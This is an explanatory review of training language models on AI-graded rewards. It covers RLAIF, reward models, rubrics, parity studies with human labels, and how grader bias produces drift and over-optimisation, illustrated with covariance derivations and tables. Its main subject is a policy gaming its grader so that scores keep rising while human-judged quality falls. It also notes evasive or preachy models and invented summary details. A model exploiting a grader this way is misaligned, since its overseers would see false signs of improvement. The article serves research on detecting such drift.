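# Training models on AI-graded signals: drift from human standards and the role of human calibration

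## What does it mean to train on AI-graded signals, and what would count as drift?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, most of it written by people. They then train it on judgements about which responses are good, so that it learns which to produce. At first these judgements came mainly from paid annotators, and the procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). More and more of them now come from another language model, largely because it is cheaper. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

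The policy is the model being trained. The AI grader is the model that judges the policy's outputs, also called an LLM judge, an autorater or, if developers trained it specifically to output scores, a reward model. The policy learns to produce outputs that the grader scores highly. The phrase "AI feedback" doesn't specify the details that determine whether people would approve of the same outputs, and whether they would still approve after hundreds of updates.

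### One round of training

Short stories make a good example because no program can check whether a story is any good. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to write them. Each training prompt asks for an original story of about 1,000 words and suggests a topic in one to five words. The model writes eight stories for each prompt. A grader has instructions to write a detailed critique of each story, deliberate about the score, and only then give a number from 0 to 100.

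Suppose (the figures are invented) that the eight stories receive 73, 70, 66, 62, 59, 55, 55 and 48. The training algorithm, a close relative of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the average, 61, from each grade and divides the result by the spread of the group, a little under 8 points. The adjusted grades are called "advantages". The 73 becomes roughly +1.5 and the 48 roughly −1.65. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights slightly, making the word sequences in stories with a positive advantage more probable and those in stories with a negative advantage less probable. Ye and Benton used 64 stories, eight on each of eight topics, for each change. The altered policy then writes a new batch, and the process repeats.

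During the round, the policy receives only the order and spacing of its own attempts, with no example of a good story. Because the algorithm subtracts the group average, a grader that adds ten points to every story produces the same training as one that adds none. Training depends on which stories the grader places above others on the same topic.

### Pairs, scores and rubrics

Besides a grade on a scale, the other common form of the signal is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe how to get such labels from a language model. They gave the model a text with two candidate summaries, asked which was better, and read off the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". These probabilities form a soft label, such as 0.6 against 0.4. Because the order of the summaries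 influences the model's choice, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the probabilities.

A pair compares two responses that already exist, whereas reinforcement learning needs a grade for every new response. Lee and colleagues therefore used the pairs to train a reward model $r$. In the basic version, where response $y_w$ beat response $y_l$ on prompt $x$, training reduces the loss

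$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the reward model scores the winner further above the loser. The finished reward model then grades the policy's responses. Some methods leave this step out: direct preference optimisation (DPO), for instance, uses the pairs to adjust the policy itself, raising the probability of the winner relative to the loser.

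The reward model learned from responses that the initial policy wrote, but as training changes the policy, the policy's responses resemble those less and less. Lee and colleagues call the reward model "stale" at that point. As an alternative, they had the language model score every new response from 1 to 10 during training, and took an average by weighting each possible score by the probability it gave to that score. This avoids the stale reward model, but any faults in the language model's own judgement remain.

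A grader can use a rubric, a written list of criteria, to compare pairs or to give scores. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. It mixes hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) with looser principles (clear organisation, engaging language). The grader goes through the criteria one at a time, and the training code combines the results into a reward, often with weights. Checking the number of artefacts takes little judgement, but deciding whether the language is engaging leaves about as much room for judgement as giving an overall grade.

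Many set-ups also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, training maximises the average of

$$(1-\beta)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the starting model, and β (0.05 in their runs) sets its weight. It is meant to keep the policy away from strange text that happens to earn high scores. But the term doesn't measure quality, so it penalizes a change that readers would welcome as much as an equally large one that they would hate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early in their set-up, but cautioned that other settings might give a different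 result. Ye and Benton did not use a KL penalty.

### The people behind "purely AI-graded" training

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). They wanted an assistant that refuses harmful requests and explains why, without paying people to label harmful answers. First they had a helpful model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers against a written principle, and rewrite them. They then trained a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, this model produced pairs of responses to harmful requests. A separate feedback model received each pair with one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and its probabilities for the two responses became the preference label. Lambert treats this work as the example that started the wider field.

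The abstract of *Constitutional AI* accurately describes training "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs", but the training still depended on human input. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness as well as 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness. The helpful model that wrote the first answers had been trained with RLHF. People had written 42,496 of the harmful requests, and the researchers wrote the principles and the worked examples in the feedback model's prompt. When some of the trained models turned out preachy, the researchers tried rewording the principles to discourage it, so human judgement of particular outputs also influenced the training through the principles.

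Other projects have their own versions of this. Lee and colleagues read about a dozen outputs by hand when they chose which saved copy of the policy to keep. Ye and Benton's grading prompt for stories requires logical coherence and describes an evaluator who generally dislikes clichés and explicit philosophising, a reasonable taste that came from a person rather than from the grader. In *APTER* (2026), a method for training on rubrics, experts can confirm a low score, overrule the AI judge, rewrite a whole rubric or repair a single criterion. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an AI agent that repeatedly revised a grader's instructions until the grader's verdicts better matched human signals, such as whether programmers accepted or dismissed a suggestion.

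"Purely AI-graded" is best read as meaning only that no person labelled the individual outputs the policy trained on. The grader still learned what makes a good story from text that people wrote, and usually from human feedback as well. An experiment that removes the last layer of human labels can measure what that layer contributed, but not how well AI grading would work without the other human input.

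### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has the reverse. Noise is error that varies from label to label, as when one reader is tired and another dislikes the genre. Bias is error that goes in the same direction every time.

The distinction matters because averaging reduces only the random error. If each label misses the right value by a fixed amount $b$ plus a random amount with standard deviation $s$, the average of $n$ independent labels still misses by $b$, but the standard deviation of its random part shrinks to $s/\sqrt{n}$. Training on many labels does something similar. A reader's bad mood favours no particular kind of story, so it slows learning without pushing the policy toward one. If an AI grader gives four extra points to every story with a dream in it, that error repeats however many stories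 it grades, and the policy will learn to include dreams.

The rule describes actual graders only roughly. AI grades can be noisy too. When Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1, a large Anthropic model, grade one story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Some AI biases are also easy to remove. The smallest labelling model that Lee and colleagues tested picked the same position in 56% of pairs even after they swapped the candidates, and averaging over both orders cancels that bias. A preference for long or florid prose has no similarly simple fix. Human labels can also be consistently wrong. Bai and colleagues traced the evasiveness of their earlier assistants to annotators who had rewarded evasive answers.

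Those annotators, however, had followed their instructions to choose the more harmless response. They were biased only relative to a different standard that the researchers came to prefer.

### What a human standard is

A usable human standard specifies the people, the conditions (their instructions, their time and what they may look up) and the outputs they judge. "What people think of the story" is too vague, because a novelist with an hour and a crowdworker with two minutes will grade the same story differently without either being mistaken. Let $H(x,y)$ be the average grade that the specified people would give to response $y$ on prompt $x$ under the specified conditions. $H$ is an empirical quantity, though it is expensive to measure.

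Acceptance of a code suggestion is a human standard in this sense. It records what programmers thought of the suggestion while they were working. A grader that predicts acceptance perfectly may still be useless for predicting what a colleague will think of the code a year later.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) starts from the same concern and advises developers not to assume that the grader's current prompt defines the target. It recommends that the people whose judgement matters write the categories and apply them independently to new cases. Independence is important because second graders who can see the first grade agree with it more often, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of automated grading for law exams. *SoK* also distinguishes two activities that are both treated as calibration. Improving the prompts or examples helps a grader apply the criteria without changing the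 standard. Refitting the weights of the criteria to human scores changes the standard, and the survey holds that an examiner has to review and adopt such a change.

### Three kinds of drift

With a standard in place, drift can have a definition. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at round $t$, $G_t$ the AI grader and $H_t$ the human standard, with both sets of grades on the same scale. The gap at round $t$ is

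$$\text{gap}_t=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_t}\big[G_t(x,y)-H_t(x,y)\big],$$

the average amount by which the grader overrates what the policy currently writes. Drift is growth in that gap. A grader that is five points too generous from the first round to the last is in error but has not drifted. Since training of the kind described above responds only to differences within a group, a gap in average scores is also an incomplete measure, and Ye and Benton instead tracked the correlation between the advantages that their cheap grader and their expert assigned to responses on the same prompt. A falling correlation means that the grader has begun to push the policy in directions the expert would not.

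Three things in the formula carry the subscript $t$, and each can open the gap by itself.

The policy can change while the grader and human opinion stay the same. It begins to write stories unlike those on which the grader's scores matched human opinion, and the scores no longer match on the new stories. The stale reward model is an example.

The grader can change, either because the training loop is designed to update it or because a supplier replaces the underlying model. *SoK* cites a finding that such replacements shifted AI judges' severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If the shift were the same for every response, group-relative training would be unaffected, but a fixed pass mark would let through far more or far fewer outputs.

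The human standard can change as well. Bai and colleagues told the people who compared their later models to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were harmless. Earlier annotators had not received this instruction, so an evasive answer that suited the old instructions could lose under the new ones.

Researchers can use a frozen set of old outputs to tell whether the grader, the human standard or the policy has changed. If the current grader's grades on the set differ from its earlier ones by more than its ordinary noise, the grader has changed. If people judge the set again under what are meant to be the same conditions and their judgments differ from before, that suggests the standard has changed. If both hold steady while the gap between the grades and human judgments grows on fresh outputs, the policy has changed. The test works only with good records, and *Engineering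 Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that each record include the versions of the grader and the rubric, the model's output and the human label.

### Stand-in experts

Tracking that gap through a training run takes thousands of judgements at many points. Few research budgets can cover that much human reading, so most controlled experiments use a stronger model in place of the human. Gao and colleagues established this approach. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimise a policy against one of the smaller models and check the policy's "true" score at every stage. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why the model standing in for the human is usually much larger than the ones trained on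 its labels. Human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size is meant to reproduce that limitation.

Researchers still use this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, trains models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to imitate it, and varies the noise in the preferences. Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1 stand in for the literary expert and used Qwen3-8B as both the policy and the cheap grader. Other experiments reverse the arrangement and have a weak model teach a strong one, to simulate, on a small scale, people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* scores the outcome by the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the student ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it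 could. Ye and Benton use the same measure and set the ceiling at the performance of a policy trained directly on the expert's grades.

Experiments like these are good evidence about how training on an imperfect copy of a judge affects a policy. If the policy eventually gets worse by the judge's own standards, the cause may have little to do with whether the judge is a person. It is harder to say how far the results carry over to people.

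The most direct check is *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which ran the same training methods on simulated and on real human preferences. The first simulated annotator, a single GPT-4 prompt, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But its choices were too consistent, so it gave qualitatively different results from human data on over-optimisation, the point past which higher scores stop meaning better outputs. Dubois and colleagues replaced it with 13 simulated annotators, built from several models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The ranking of methods in simulation then closely followed the ranking with human data (a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models they had trained themselves).

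That supports using the results to judge which of two methods is better. It is weaker support for absolute quantities, such as how many human labels a run needs or how many steps it takes to go wrong, since those presumably depend on how people vary. Random flips imitate carelessness but not differences in taste, such as when half of readers like spare prose and half like lush prose.

The stand-in and the grader are also both language models, trained on much the same kind of text. Where they share a blind spot, the experiment shows no gap, although a human reader would see one. Stand-in experiments therefore probably understate drift from human standards, by an amount the experiments cannot measure. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their expert simplifies real expert preferences, and one detail of their study shows a limit of this sort. Training directly on the expert's grades raised the average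 story's score by 39 points, but further training caused mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety, and they stopped the run manually. A grader that reads one story at a time cannot detect this loss of variety.

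## How close to human standards has training on AI labels alone come?

Lee and colleagues at Google compared training on AI labels with training on human labels in a paper published in 2023 and revised in 2024. They had people and a model label the same pairs of responses, then trained one policy on each set of labels. Human raters liked the two policies about equally, which was the clearest early evidence that AI labels could stand in for human ones.

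### The comparison at Google

The experiment covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a conversation, and answering harmlessly. The human labels came from existing datasets, which were OpenAI's 92,000 comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's more than 40,000 comparisons for each kind of dialogue. Google's PaLM 2 Large judged the same pairs to produce the AI labels. Each set of labels trained a reward model, and each reward model trained a copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Apart from the source of the labels, the two setups were almost identical.

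Raters then saw a prompt with responses from several policies and ranked the responses without ties. Three raters judged each of roughly 2,000 sets. The table shows how often raters preferred the first policy named. "Start" is the model before reinforcement learning, and the adjusted columns estimate the result for responses of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted |
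|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs start | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels vs start | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels vs human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Adjusting for length matters because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model (164 and 161 characters on average, against 132), and readers often favour length. Lee and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the results for summaries of equal length. The adjustment removes more than half of the trained policies' margin over the starting model, but it affects both equally, so they remain at parity.

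Raters, who judged each response separately, called 88% of answers from the policy trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. Harmlessness is a narrow standard, however, because an assistant that refused every request would presumably score very well.

The reward models differed more than the policies did. On pairs of summaries that neither reward model had seen, the one trained on human labels picked the summary people preferred 79.3% of the time, against 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. For helpful dialogue the gap was wider, at 76.0% against 67.8%. Part of the gap arises because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. But accuracy on such pairs also predicted policy quality poorly. A reward model trained on AI labels from a very simple prompt reached 77.9%, yet its policy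 lost 59% of head-to-head comparisons with the policy from the 74.2% model. Lee and colleagues concluded that the real test of a reward model is how people judge a policy trained with it.

Policies with equal win rates can also have different faults. When the researchers read the summaries, they found that the policy trained on human labels sometimes made up plausible details, such as the age of a post's author. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and it ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post had asked no such question. A blind ranking of 70 examples was too small to establish whether these patterns were general. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the researchers corrected for length.

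### Does the grader have to be stronger than the policy?

In the main experiment a large model labelled the training data for a small one, so the gains might have come from the large model's superior knowledge. To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation run with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller. Its labels matched human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. People still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% with the large labeller (the difference fell just short of statistical significance).

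Training worked better still when the small model scored responses directly, with no reward model in between. People preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 74% of the time (65% after the length adjustment), and to the policy trained on the small model's pairwise labels 60% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the grader and the starting policy were the same saved model, and raters still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. Training on AI labels can therefore produce at least some improvement by human standards without using a stronger model.

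The usual explanation is that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested this for fiction. A model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs, and picked the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, preferred these picks to single attempts, and its preference was stronger when the model had more stories to choose from. The advantage was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. A model's verdicts can therefore identify output that is better than what it typically writes, though a weaker model's verdicts do this less well.

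### How much of the gain comes from a stronger teacher

A strong model can grade a weaker model's answers or write answers for it to copy. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked which use is better. Open-source developers at the time commonly fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference labels from GPT-4. The second stage usually brought a large improvement. Developers credited this to AI feedback, but the second stage was also the first to use the stronger GPT-4.

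To separate the two explanations, Sharma and colleagues ran a control. They kept the prompts fixed, had GPT-4 write the answers, and fine-tuned the models on those answers with no feedback stage. Feedback had raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points for most models first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat that result for every base model they tried. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and did the grading, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The same pattern appeared with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

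They illustrate a likely reason with a toy problem of 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Copying the teacher moves the student to the teacher's level. Feedback on the student's own attempts can only reinforce the better ones, so it can't reinforce answers from the top fifth if the student almost never produces them.

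The gain from GPT-4's feedback also depended on the base model. Llama 7B, an older model from Meta, gained little. Its win rate was 45.0% when trained on its own labelled responses and only 47.6% when trained on those of the more capable Mistral 7B. Mistral did nearly as well when trained on Llama's responses (68.5%) as on its own (71.1%).

No humans judged these results. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The judge was GPT-4, which had also supplied the feedback. That should favour the policies trained on that feedback, so their failure to win is more striking. But GPT-4 may rate answers higher when they resemble its own, which would give imitation an advantage it might not have with human readers.

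The criticism applies to only part of the Google study. Its summariser began as a model fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. Because the users' summaries were such weak demonstrations, the small model might have gained as much by copying summaries from PaLM 2 Large, but Lee and colleagues do not report that comparison. The criticism does not affect the head-to-head result, since both policies started from the same model. It also does not affect the helpful-dialogue result in which the grader and the policy were identical.

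### From checkable answers to matters of taste

Since 2025 much of the research has moved from overall verdicts to rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. GPT-4o-mini graded responses against the checklist, and the grades served as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model trained this way scored up to 7% better, in relative terms, than one trained on an overall score from 1 to 10. GPQA is scored against an answer key, so a lenient judge cannot explain the gain.

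The evidence from medicine is less clear. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote and a model applies. Gunjal and colleagues compared training on these rubrics with training on AI-written ones. The physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, and the AI-written rubrics gave 35.9% if the AI had seen a reference answer when writing them. Without a reference answer, the AI-written rubrics gave 32.0%, almost the same as the 31.7% from training on a plain score that compared each response with a reference answer. A plain score with no reference gave 23.9%. Much of the apparent benefit of rubrics therefore depends on the reference answers, which bring in knowledge from outside the grader. The evidence is also weaker than on GPQA because GPT-4o-mini both graded responses during training and scored the results.

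Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks of answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that checking the final answer does not check the reasoning behind it, and describes work that uses rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematics.

Instruction following falls in between, since a program can check some requirements, such as word count, but not others, such as whether a letter sounds sincere. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, used no human preference labels and instead combined a rubric for the prompt, an overall score, and small programs that check explicit requirements such as length. After about 800 training steps, Qwen3-4B rose from 29.4 to 35.9 on IFBench, which tests compliance with precise instructions, and from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative-writing benchmark that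 relies on a model's judgement. The scales aren't comparable, but the more impressive gain is harder to interpret because it depends more on whether the judge shares human taste.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. Other models extracted a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of several thousand published papers. A frozen copy of the Qwen model then graded the plans against those criteria, which the model being trained could not see. Machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the evaluation, preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the criteria. The grader was no stronger than the model it graded, but it had information from human scientists about what a good plan for each goal should contain.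 Goel and colleagues had to impose a strict length limit because early runs had produced much longer plans.

Fiction has no such hidden information. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, and a frozen copy of the model compared the stories in pairs on general criteria such as plot and character development. The researchers added a criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

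This is good evidence of improvement by human standards. But when AI models judge in place of people, the measured improvement depends a lot on which model is the judge. On one writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model 69.3% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus only 59.2%. According to GPT-5.2, the trained model also still lost 60% of comparisons with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model of the same family. When Motwani and colleagues repeated the training at other sizes, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat its own starting point just 54.6% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so 75.2% of the time. Apparently, a grader as strong as the model it trains is enough only if both are already fairly capable.

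The form of the reward mattered more for fiction than for medicine. Replacing pairwise comparisons with absolute scores cut the fiction model's win rate from 73.9% to 55.7%, while the same change lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria. A grader can decide fairly reliably whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, but whether a story has a clear plot is easier to judge by comparing it with another story.

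*Writer-R1* (2026) also trains writing models on changing rubrics. Four experts scored responses without knowing which model had written them. They gave the paper's 8-billion-parameter model 0.741 and its 4-billion-parameter model 0.708, compared with 0.684 for LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter writing model. The experts used the same benchmark criteria as the AI judges, so their scores measure how well the writing met those criteria and may not reflect which pieces they would have chosen to read.

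All of these human evaluations compare a trained model with its starting point or with another model. None compares training on AI grades with training on human labels for the same task, as Lee and colleagues did to test for parity. A model can win 70% of comparisons with its starting point and still fall well short of what training on human labels would have achieved.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tests labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four annotators compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained on the 50,000 original human labels from Anthropic's dialogue data. The probe-labelled policies did worse when trained with DPO, but the one trained with a related method called IPO did better. The study's explanation is that DPO is more sensitive to label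 noise. With only 250 comparisons, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so small differences mean little. Still, the reversal suggests that parity with human labels depends on the training algorithm as well as the labels.

### What developers disclose

Published research offers more evidence on whether AI labels can replace human ones than on how far companies have replaced them. The counts in *Constitutional AI* imply that AI models made about 57% of the comparisons used to train its reward model. That overall share is a poor guide to who set the standard, because AI models made all the harmlessness comparisons and people made all the helpfulness ones.

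More recent disclosures tend to describe the kinds of reward used in training. Weng and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, model-written judgements and programmatic checks matter in large-scale training. An outsider can't tell from a list of methods how many human judgements remained, or whether people wrote the rubrics, corrected the grader or only tested the finished model.

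Combining human and AI labels does not necessarily improve results. When Lee and colleagues trained a summarisation reward model on both, the resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Although they found that AI and human labels performed comparably, they recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

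### From one run to many

The Google result comes from the end of one training run. Lee and colleagues collected the labels once, trained each reward model once, and trained the policy for eight passes over the posts (roughly 7,000 updates). They then chose among four saved versions with high rewards, so they could have kept an earlier one if a policy had deteriorated towards the end.

In the notation of the previous section, parity means that at the chosen stopping point $T$

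$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T^{\text{AI}}}[H(x,y)]\approx\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T^{\text{human}}}[H(x,y)],$$

where the two policies differ in who labelled their training pairs. This does not rule out drift, since two policies can be equally good at $T$ while one is still improving and the other has begun to decline.

Parity does show that the errors in the AI labels were not serious enough to spoil a run of that length on those tasks. A second run could start from a policy that people like as much as one trained on human labels, but it is uncertain whether the AI labels would be as good the second time. The 78% agreement between PaLM 2 Large and human annotators on summaries was measured only on pairs where the annotators had been highly confident. As a policy improves, its responses probably become harder to tell apart, and the test left out such close pairs.

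Small habits can also build up over several runs. A stock question at the end of a few summaries barely affects a win rate, but if the grader slightly favours it, each run starts from a policy that already uses it more often.

Detecting this would require human ratings at several points in a long training run, for policies trained on both kinds of label. In the human evaluations described here, people rated only finished models, because of the cost. Goel and colleagues, for example, say they reserved their experts for the final evaluation. Motwani and colleagues tracked their fiction models for 1,300 steps, but used GPT-5.2 as the judge. The model trained on a fixed rubric levelled off early, winning 55% to 65% of comparisons with the original model, while the one trained on changing criteria kept improving, to about 75%. A human evaluation at step 300 could therefore have made the two methods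 look much more alike than they did later.

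## Why does quality fall while a fixed grader's scores rise?

When training against one grader runs longer than it did in the Google study, the grader's scores tend to keep rising, but the outputs often eventually get worse. This can happen even if the grader never changes and agreed well with people at first.

### The covariance condition

Let $J$ be the grader's score for a response, and split it into two parts:

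$$J(x,y)=H(x,y)+B(x,y).$$

$H$ is the human standard, as before, and $B$ is the grader's bias, which is positive when the grader overrates a response. A uniform bias has no effect on training, so only the variation in $B$ among the policy's responses to the same prompt matters.

If a small training step changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, the new probability is

$$\pi'(y)=\pi(y)\,\big[1+\eta\,(J(y)-\bar J)\big],$$

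where $\bar J$ is the average score and η is a small step size. Multiplying by $H$ and adding over all responses gives the change in the average human grade:

$$\Delta\bar H=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(J-\bar J)\,H\big]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,J)=\eta\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(H)+\mathrm{Cov}(H,B)\big].$$

The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be high on the same responses and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. The same calculation for the grader's own score gives $\Delta\bar J=\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(J)$, which is never negative. So the grader's average score rises as long as responses differ in score, but quality rises only while $\mathrm{Var}(H)+\mathrm{Cov}(H,B)$ is positive.

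If $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_B$ are the spreads (standard deviations) of quality and bias, and ρ is the correlation between them, quality falls when

$$\sigma_H+\rho\,\sigma_B<0.$$

A negative correlation is not enough for this. The bias must also vary more than the quality does.

Ye and Benton derive the same condition in a similar way. They show that, to a first approximation, a training step changes the expert's average score in proportion to the average product of the expert's scores and the grader's advantages. The derivation assumes that training can change each response's probability independently. In a real model, all responses depend on the same weights, so rewarding one story also changes the probability of stories that nobody graded. This may be one reason expert scores did not always rise in their runs when the grader's and expert's scores were positively correlated. The covariance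 predicts only whether one small step raises or lowers the expert's average score, and the result of many steps can differ.

### Best of 16, early and late in training

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that the policy writes 16 responses, we keep only the one the grader scores highest, and $H$ and $B$ follow normal distributions. The largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. That response's score therefore exceeds the average by $1.766\,\sigma_J$, and its quality differs from the average by $1.766\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,J)/\sigma_J$.

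The table shows this calculation for two invented cases. In the early case, responses differ a lot in quality, and the bias is small and unrelated to quality. In the late case, responses have become similar in quality, and the bias varies more and tends to favour the worse ones.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of quality, $\sigma_H$ | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Spread of bias, $\sigma_B$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
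| Correlation of quality and bias | 0 | −0.5 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}(H,J)$ | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| Change in the grader's score | +1.97 | +1.24 |
| Change in quality | +1.58 | −0.08 |
| Change in bias | +0.39 | +1.31 |

Early on, 80% of the increase in the grader's score is real improvement. Later, the score still rises by more than a point while quality falls slightly, so anyone watching only the score would think the model was still improving.

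The last row shows drift, the growth of the gap between the grader and the human standard. The gap already widens in the early case, when outputs are improving. Drift therefore begins before quality declines, and a test that only measures whether outputs are improving will miss its first stage.

A run moves from the early case to the late one because of limits on what the policy can do. Repeated selection alone does not cause the change. If $H$ and $B$ stayed normally distributed, small training steps of this kind would shift their averages but leave their spreads and correlation the same, so quality would keep rising indefinitely. After some training, however, the policy writes about as well as it can, so its responses differ less in quality. The features that earn undeserved points may have more room to grow, and past a certain amount they reduce quality. For example, extra detail helps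 a medical answer until there is so much that the patient can no longer find the advice.

### The measured curve, and graders that reason

Measurements of this pattern go back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments, in which a large model stood in for the human. As training went on, the small reward models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

Their graders produced a score directly. Many newer graders write out their reasoning first and do better on standard tests of graders. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether they also do better as the source of reward.

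Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as their stand-in expert. It scored responses in whole numbers from 0 to 9, and they used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train graders from the Qwen3 family. The non-reasoning graders, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The main reasoning graders, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the expert's written reasoning along with its score, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the expert's. Liu and colleagues used each grader to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, then had the expert score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

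The table gives each grader's agreement with the expert on 738 held-out examples, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The last column gives the result of training policies against that grader.

| Grader | Parameters | Agreement with expert | Did the expert's scores for the policies collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 14 billion | 87.8 | Yes |
| No reasoning, given the expert's rubrics | 14 billion | 89.7 | Yes |
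| Reasoning, never shown the expert's | 8 billion | 86.0 | Yes |
| Reasoning learned from the expert | 4 billion | 85.9 | No |
| Reasoning learned from the expert | 8 billion | 89.3 | No |

The graders' agreement figures are nearly equal and do not predict which graders lead to over-optimisation. The one with the highest agreement did, while one with almost the lowest did not. Among non-reasoning graders, larger ones delayed the decline in quality and raised the peak, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented the decline. Longer reasoning helped. When Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter grader on shorter versions of the expert's reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens (word fragments) instead of 982, the resulting policies were worse on average.

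The covariance condition suggests why agreement between the grader and the expert on the test set is a poor guide to training. The 738 test responses came from other models, but training depends on how the grader and the expert compare on the responses the policy is currently writing. After several hundred steps, those are very different from the test responses.

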